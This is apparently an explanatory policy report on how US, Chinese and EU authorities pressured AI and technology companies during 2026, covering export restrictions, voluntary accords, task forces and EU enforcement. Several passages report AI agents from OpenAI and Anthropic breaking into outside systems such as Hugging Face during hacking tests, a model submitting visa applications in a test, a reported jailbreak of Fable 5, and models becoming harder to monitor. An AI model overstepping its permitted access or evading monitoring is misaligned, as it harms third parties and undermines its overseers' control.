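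Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. It still completed its record share sale the day before Michael spoke, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple it. Hegseth's wider boycott might have, because it would have forced Anthropic's cloud providers, which also work for the military, to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic's survival is partly evidence that courts can prevent such a boycott.

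### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users because of the model's ability to hack, though no law required it to. The company also offered to help the government defend against the risks.

The restricted release made Anthropic more useful to the government that was blacklisting it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. By August officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. Lin cited these discussions as further evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

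The Cairo Review describes the restricted release as a precedent for state control. A developer that says a model is too dangerous to sell freely has accepted that somebody must decide who gets it. Officials can now reasonably ask why a private company should make that choice alone, though it does not follow that the government must make it.

The Trump administration was divided over how to respond. It withdrew a draft executive order in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. The new order created a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to frontier models before release. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and agree to keep what they learn confidential. The order rejected licences and compulsory approval for these models.

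A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. If so, the process is less voluntary than it appears in the order, because the government also buys AI, licenses chip exports and can investigate the companies. How much a developer loses by taking part depends on timing. Thirty days would be about a third of the lead that the best closed models held over open-weight ones in December, but a developer would lose little if the government's tests ran alongside its own.

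### The suspension of Fable 5

The limits of a voluntary system became clear almost immediately. Anthropic had judged Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model, safe enough for the public. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic responded by taking both offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round the model's safeguards, but had provided no evidence or details. The company complied but maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

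Much of the episode remains disputed or secret. Outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the jailbreak was without seeing it. Amazon's motives for reportedly alerting officials are also unclear, since it invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The Cairo Review considers it possible that the government had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but unlikely that this was its main reason for acting.

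It is also unclear who had the authority to decide. The most likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. But the decision seems to have involved the White House, intelligence agencies, a cloud provider and Anthropic itself, with no established procedure for settling disagreements. The Cairo Review predicts that this gap will lead to demands for formal review and more government power. A clear procedure could also protect companies, if it required officials to give reasons and let a court check them.

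### Public shares in AI companies

In early June Trump also showed interest in the government owning shares in the leading AI developers. His administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government had leverage over Intel because it had promised the company billions of dollars in grants, which it converted into shares. It has made no comparable grants to Anthropic or OpenAI, so it would have to buy shares, persuade the companies to hand them over, or get Congress to pass a law.

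Senator Marsha Blackburn went further in a draft bill that mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. According to the Cairo Review, this suggests contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

### Breaches by AI agents, and a federal inquiry

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Almost 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests. These incidents changed what officials asked of developers. The Fable 5 dispute had been about what customers might do with a released model. But checks before release come too late to prevent harm that agents cause while their developers are still testing them, as happened at Hugging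 Face.

At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, so this inquiry has more legal force than the voluntary tests. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not cause it, though it may have made it more urgent.

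### The White House accord

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The White House chose a voluntary accord instead, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The signatories promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, and work with independent auditors. An independent committee would supervise the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

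On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

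The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with the technology. Its members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

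The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Michael is building a system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These reports could give the government early warning of an attack. But Anthropic would have to report its failures to an official who calls it a security risk on television, and other companies might also hesitate to report theirs after seeing how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

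The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. When the task force asks, federal prosecutors are to notify it before opening AI investigations or bringing charges. The National Law Review notes that this could slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another office to approach. The notification requirement also gives officials in Washington more influence over which cases go ahead.

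### What the companies promised in December

The Super Intelligence Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
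| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

These commitments are more specific than the September promises, and the second responds directly to the summer's breaches. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check companies against. Each company also hires its own auditor, as companies do for their finances, but in financial auditing the law sets accounting standards and regulators can punish an auditor who ignores fraud. The published commitments include no equivalent.

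The cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list of those present. Amazon's part in the Fable 5 affair suggests that a cloud company may notice a problem before the government does, so the absence of both companies is an obvious gap in the accord.

At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and secret messages, pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The government wanted to reassure the public as well as supervise the companies.

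### Congress and the states

The November elections have not yet changed any of these arrangements, because the new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027. The Democrats' victory could lead to more scrutiny, because in any chamber they control they can summon executives and officials to testify, and they could use the budget to pressure the task force. But Trump can veto a new law. Many winning candidates are sceptical about data centres, but we cannot infer from this how they would vote on testing models.

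State AI laws have survived several federal attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced a task force for that purpose in January 2026. The department's new Super Intelligence Task Force has taken over its work. But only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so the executive order did not repeal any. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has also asked companies for incident reports, but it backs the request with the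 threat of its displeasure rather than fines.

### Which measures bind, and what explains them

Very few of the federal measures would survive a company's refusal and a good lawyer.

| Measure | Legal basis | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Nothing since January 2025 |
| "All lawful uses" clause | The Pentagon's freedom to set contract terms | Losing Pentagon contracts |
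| Designation upheld in September | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Exclusion from contractors' Pentagon work too |
| Hegseth's wider boycott | Section 3252, according to the government | Nothing while Lin's ruling stands |
| June executive order | None that compels developers | No legal penalty |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Probably export control law | Untested, because Anthropic complied |
| FTC inquiry | Consumer protection and competition law | Court orders and lawsuits |
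| September accord | None | The White House's disapproval |

Government pressure has often worked without a firm legal basis. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline while disputing the reasons, and six companies accepted deadlines that no court would enforce. They probably complied partly because the government has many other ways to hurt them. They may also have acted out of self-interest, since a breach by one company's agents damages public trust in all of them.

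The Pentagon had a military reason to want fewer restrictions on Claude, and the appeals court accepted it. But that reason does not explain why an arts agency had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to give up their chatbots. Those penalties look like an attempt to make an example of the company, as Lin found.

The handling of Fable 5 and the demand for incident reports make more sense as efforts to protect the country from hacking. A column in Mint predicts that Washington will strictly control public access to the strongest models for this reason. It notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions national security 22 times and existential risks to humanity three times. These counts suggest what the company thinks could affect its business, but they are weak evidence of what the government will do. Destabilisation in the stricter sense, a threat to the government's ability to rule,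 hardly appears in the official reasons. The closest is Hegseth's objection to any supplier holding a veto over the military.

Commercial policy best explains why the government has held back from regulating its AI companies. The June order rejected licensing, the new task force did not discuss new rules, and the Justice Department's memorandum calls for innovation "without burdensome regulation". The government has also left the companies to write their own safety standards, which it probably would not have done if it mainly feared them.

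Presidential power explains the severity of the Pentagon dispute better than it explains the other attempts to control AI companies. Trump has preferred arrangements that give him a direct role, including an accord he signed and a task force that reports to his office. But Biden also acted by executive order, and any president might do the same when technology moves faster than Congress. A later president could abandon the June order, the task force and the accord in a day, as Trump abandoned the reporting duties Biden had imposed.

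## How have China, the European Union and others limited the power of technology companies?

American officials have mostly influenced AI companies through pressure that a later president could drop. China and the European Union have used fines, bans and binding orders, though many of their targets were internet platforms rather than AI developers. A company can obey such an order without losing power, and a government that weakens a company can keep the power for itself. For each measure, we can therefore ask whether the company changed its conduct, whether it lost power and whether the government gained power.

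### China's campaign of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese regulators stifled innovation and that the country's banks behaved like pawnshops. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

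The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping personally stopped the sale after Ma's speech. But regulators also had a financial reason to intervene. Ant arranged a huge amount of consumer lending but kept only about 2% of it on its own books, so banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted. The day before the suspension, regulators had proposed making online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans themselves. The speech probably hastened the intervention, but regulators might well have acted without it.

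The campaign soon reached other companies. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York that June. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Didi, and then ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and was fined 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) the next month. Ant was fined 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion) in July 2023, after Ma had given up control of the company. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the government was willing to wreck a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

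Investors lost far more than the companies paid in fines. Alibaba's market value fell from about $850 billion in late October 2020 to about $170 billion two years later, a loss more than 200 times the size of its fine. Didi's share price fell by more than 80% between its New York listing and its delisting. A general slump in technology shares explains little of Alibaba's fall, because America's Nasdaq index ended those two years only slightly lower. But China's lockdowns, new competitors and the threat that American regulators would expel Chinese companies from US exchanges also hurt Alibaba, so the campaign cost its shareholders at most the whole loss.

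The government began to retreat in March 2022, when Vice-Premier Liu He promised to support the markets and end the campaign soon. Alibaba's American shares rose by 37% that day. The economy explains the retreat better than fear of falling behind in chatbots does. Growth slowed to about 3% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so fear of falling behind cannot explain why the retreat began, though it may explain why it continued. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting of business leaders.

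Chinese regulators ended their campaign against technology companies but kept the powers they had gained. Since February 2022, for example, a platform that holds personal data on more than a million users has needed a cybersecurity review before listing its shares abroad.

Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, has meanwhile become one of the companies that Beijing relies on most for AI. In February 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI over three years. The government could easily fine it again, but investors who remember 2021 would expect worse to follow, and Chinese AI companies would then find it harder to raise money for chips and engineers. Even when a government can easily break one company, doing so can seriously set back the innovation it needs from the others.

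### Shares, Party committees, computers and passports

Beijing also has quieter ways to influence AI companies. The best documented is a small state shareholding, often called a golden share, with special rights that give the state more influence than a stake of that size normally would. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The social network Weibo has told American investors about a similar arrangement, which includes a veto over certain decisions.

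The state seems to use these shares mainly to control news and video. ByteDance also makes Doubao, a popular chatbot, but there is no good public evidence that the state's director has influenced its AI work. State funds own ordinary shares in some specialised AI developers, including Zhipu. Those investments may also give officials influence, but they do not prove that officials have a veto.

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to let it operate. ByteDance's founder publicly apologised in 2018 after regulators closed one of the company's apps, and promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company. Party organisations in companies are publicly documented, but it is much less clear whether a Party committee at an AI developer can overrule the managers on what to build or release.

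The Chinese state also owns computers that AI companies can use. State telecoms companies run large data centres, a national programme has been building more in the western provinces since 2022, and some cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. But Alibaba and Tencent have their own data centres, and there is no well-documented case of Beijing cutting off a named AI developer's access to computing power to make it obey.

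The evidence for travel limits is the weakest. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such limits would make sense for a government that fears losing expertise, because engineers can take methods abroad without copying any files.

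### Meta's purchase of Manus

In the clearest case of Chinese intervention in an AI company, China blocked Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research and coding. Butterfly Effect started in China but moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after raising money from the American investor Benchmark, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. It also cut its staff in China and stopped offering its service there. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

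On 27 April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for national security prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it. The announcement, reproduced in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gives no reasons beyond "laws and regulations". In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

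Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that the deal appeared to take place outside China, because Meta is American and Manus was registered in Singapore. Meta had already completed the purchase and begun to build Manus's technology into its own products when Beijing issued its order. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that Beijing strongly intended to deter similar deals and wanted leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. The same person thought the order was mostly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo.

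That prediction was wrong. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Meta cut Manus off from its internal data and told its staff to stop using the product. In August Manus told its users that it had to separate from Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Manus resumed independent operations in September. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that the founders and investors bought the company back.

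Neither company has explained in detail why it complied. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers supplied about 11% of its revenue in 2024, so Beijing could have hurt it. The founders may have been under more direct pressure. The Decoder reports that the authorities restricted two of them from leaving China in March. AFP's article on Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, describes the restriction as reported but not confirmed. It adds that both men later appeared at a product launch in Singapore. If there was a ban, it seems to have ended once the deal was undone.

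Manus did well after the separation. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Chinese investment firms. Press reports had put its value at about $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, though the company did not confirm this. Global Times reports in *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* that Manus is also hiring people to build products for China. Beijing therefore recovered the company without destroying it, which the methods it used on Didi might have done.

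Any harm is more likely to show up in companies that do not yet exist. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, says that Chinese AI companies may still go abroad. But founders now know that moving to Singapore may not let them sell to an American buyer. Some will stay in China, while others may leave before hiring anyone there. In the same period, China's securities regulator tightened the rules for companies that list through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

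### European powers over general-purpose AI

The European Union has few frontier developers, so its main leverage is access to its market. Its AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

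The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion if its revenue continued at the third-quarter pace for a year. Its operating loss in that quarter was nine times as much, so a fine would probably worry it less than an order to stop serving some 450 million Europeans. But such an order would also take the model away from European businesses, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

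The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent testing. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. A developer can be fined for a false answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.

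In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

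The Commission may not have the authority to punish these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. If that argument fails, the EU's strongest AI law will not apply when a dangerous model first gets out of its developer's control.

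Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell the Commission. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance about how much compute a developer has used.

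In July 2026 the EU delayed another part of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The delay also postpones a requirement that many public bodies assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before using it. Duties on general-purpose models are not affected, so the delay gives more freedom to governments that want to use AI on their citizens than to frontier developers.

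### Opening Android to rival assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act targets economic power more directly by setting rules for *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that other companies must go through to reach customers. Google is one because its Android system runs on about 60% of European users' phones. If Google's Gemini assistant can see what is on the screen and operate other apps while rival assistants cannot, Google's control of phones could also give it control of AI assistants.

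On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to 11 Android features. Users will be able to wake their chosen assistant by voice and let it carry out tasks in other apps. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026). For five of the most sensitive features, Google can require assistants to be certified by an outside body first. A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that search the web, starting in January 2027.

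The two orders impose no fine, but breaching them could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Clubic's *Bruxelles : Google doit ouvrir Android aux IA tierces*. Google objects that the orders weaken privacy and security. It has a commercial reason to object, but an assistant that can read messages and listen continuously would be dangerous if someone malicious controlled it. The orders still require users' consent, and the Commission says courts can review them.

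Apple responded to similar demands by keeping its new AI version of Siri out of the EU. It said the law would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), the Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and had instead asked for a blanket exemption. Apple was within its rights, and its decision shows that a large company can put pressure on a regulator by making customers wait for a product.

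A week after the Android order, the Commission fined Google €890 million for earlier breaches of the same law. Antena 3's *Google face cea mai mare schimbare a motorului său de căutare* reports that €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. The fine was about 0.25% of the yearly revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

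Google has since begun to change its European search results. According to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*, specialised services such as Expedia will appear at the top of some pages, but Google's algorithm will still decide their order. Google calls this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history and says that earlier changes cut direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. That figure is Google's own, and the company would like the public to blame the law, but it suggests the rules could help big booking sites more than small hotels.

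### American pressure on Brussels

The United States government treats much of this enforcement as an attack on American companies. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The US Trade Representative said the Google fine "creates uncertainty" for the US-EU trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The next day Trump threatened new tariffs, Campbell (2026) reports in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*.

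The Commission issued the fine even though it knew tariffs were possible, so American pressure has not stopped enforcement. The pressure may have made enforcement milder or slower, since the fine was far below the legal maximum and the Commission has moved cautiously against OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Commission could also be cautious because the evidence is incomplete and the law is new, and nobody outside it can tell how much of the delay is due to American pressure.

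### Italy and Brazil

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used data, adding an age check and giving Europeans a way to object to its training on their data.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. Meta could have paid the fine indefinitely, so it must have complied more out of fear of stronger measures or of losing a large market. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier to opt out. Meta changed how it treated people's data but lost no lasting power.

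### What the measures achieved

| Measure | Did the company change its conduct? | Did its power fall? | Did the government's power grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi | Yes | Yes, substantially | Yes, through new rules and board seats |
| China's order on Manus | Yes, Meta gave the company up | Meta lost a product, and Manus lost the freedom to sell itself to Meta | Yes, over companies that had moved abroad |
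| EU orders and fine against Google | Partly, with most Android changes due in 2027 | No sign of it yet | Yes, subject to review by courts |
| EU questions to AI developers | No public evidence yet | No | Yes in law, but the strongest powers are unused |
| Data orders in Italy and Brazil | Yes | No | Slightly |

Governments have found it much easier to change what a company does than to reduce its power. Only China has clearly weakened companies as large as Alibaba, and competitors contributed to that. Pinduoduo, a rival shopping platform, briefly overtook Alibaba in market value in late 2023. Alibaba's promise to stop requiring merchants to sell only on its site probably helped Pinduoduo, but so did Pinduoduo's low prices.

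China also acted much faster. It stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech, whereas the EU opened its Android proceedings in January 2026 and gave Google until August 2027 to comply. That is a long time in a market where a lead lasts only a few months. But the EU published its proposed measures for comment and must defend its orders before independent judges. Ant had no comparable protection, and a government that can stop a company this quickly for a good reason can also do so simply because the company criticised it.

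The two approaches also differ in who gains the power that companies lose. In China, much of it goes to the state, which can then use a company's data, managers and technology for its own ends. The Digital Markets Act is meant to give it to competitors. These may be large American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, are among those best placed to use the access that Google must provide. The Commission could therefore strengthen both companies under this law while investigating them under another.
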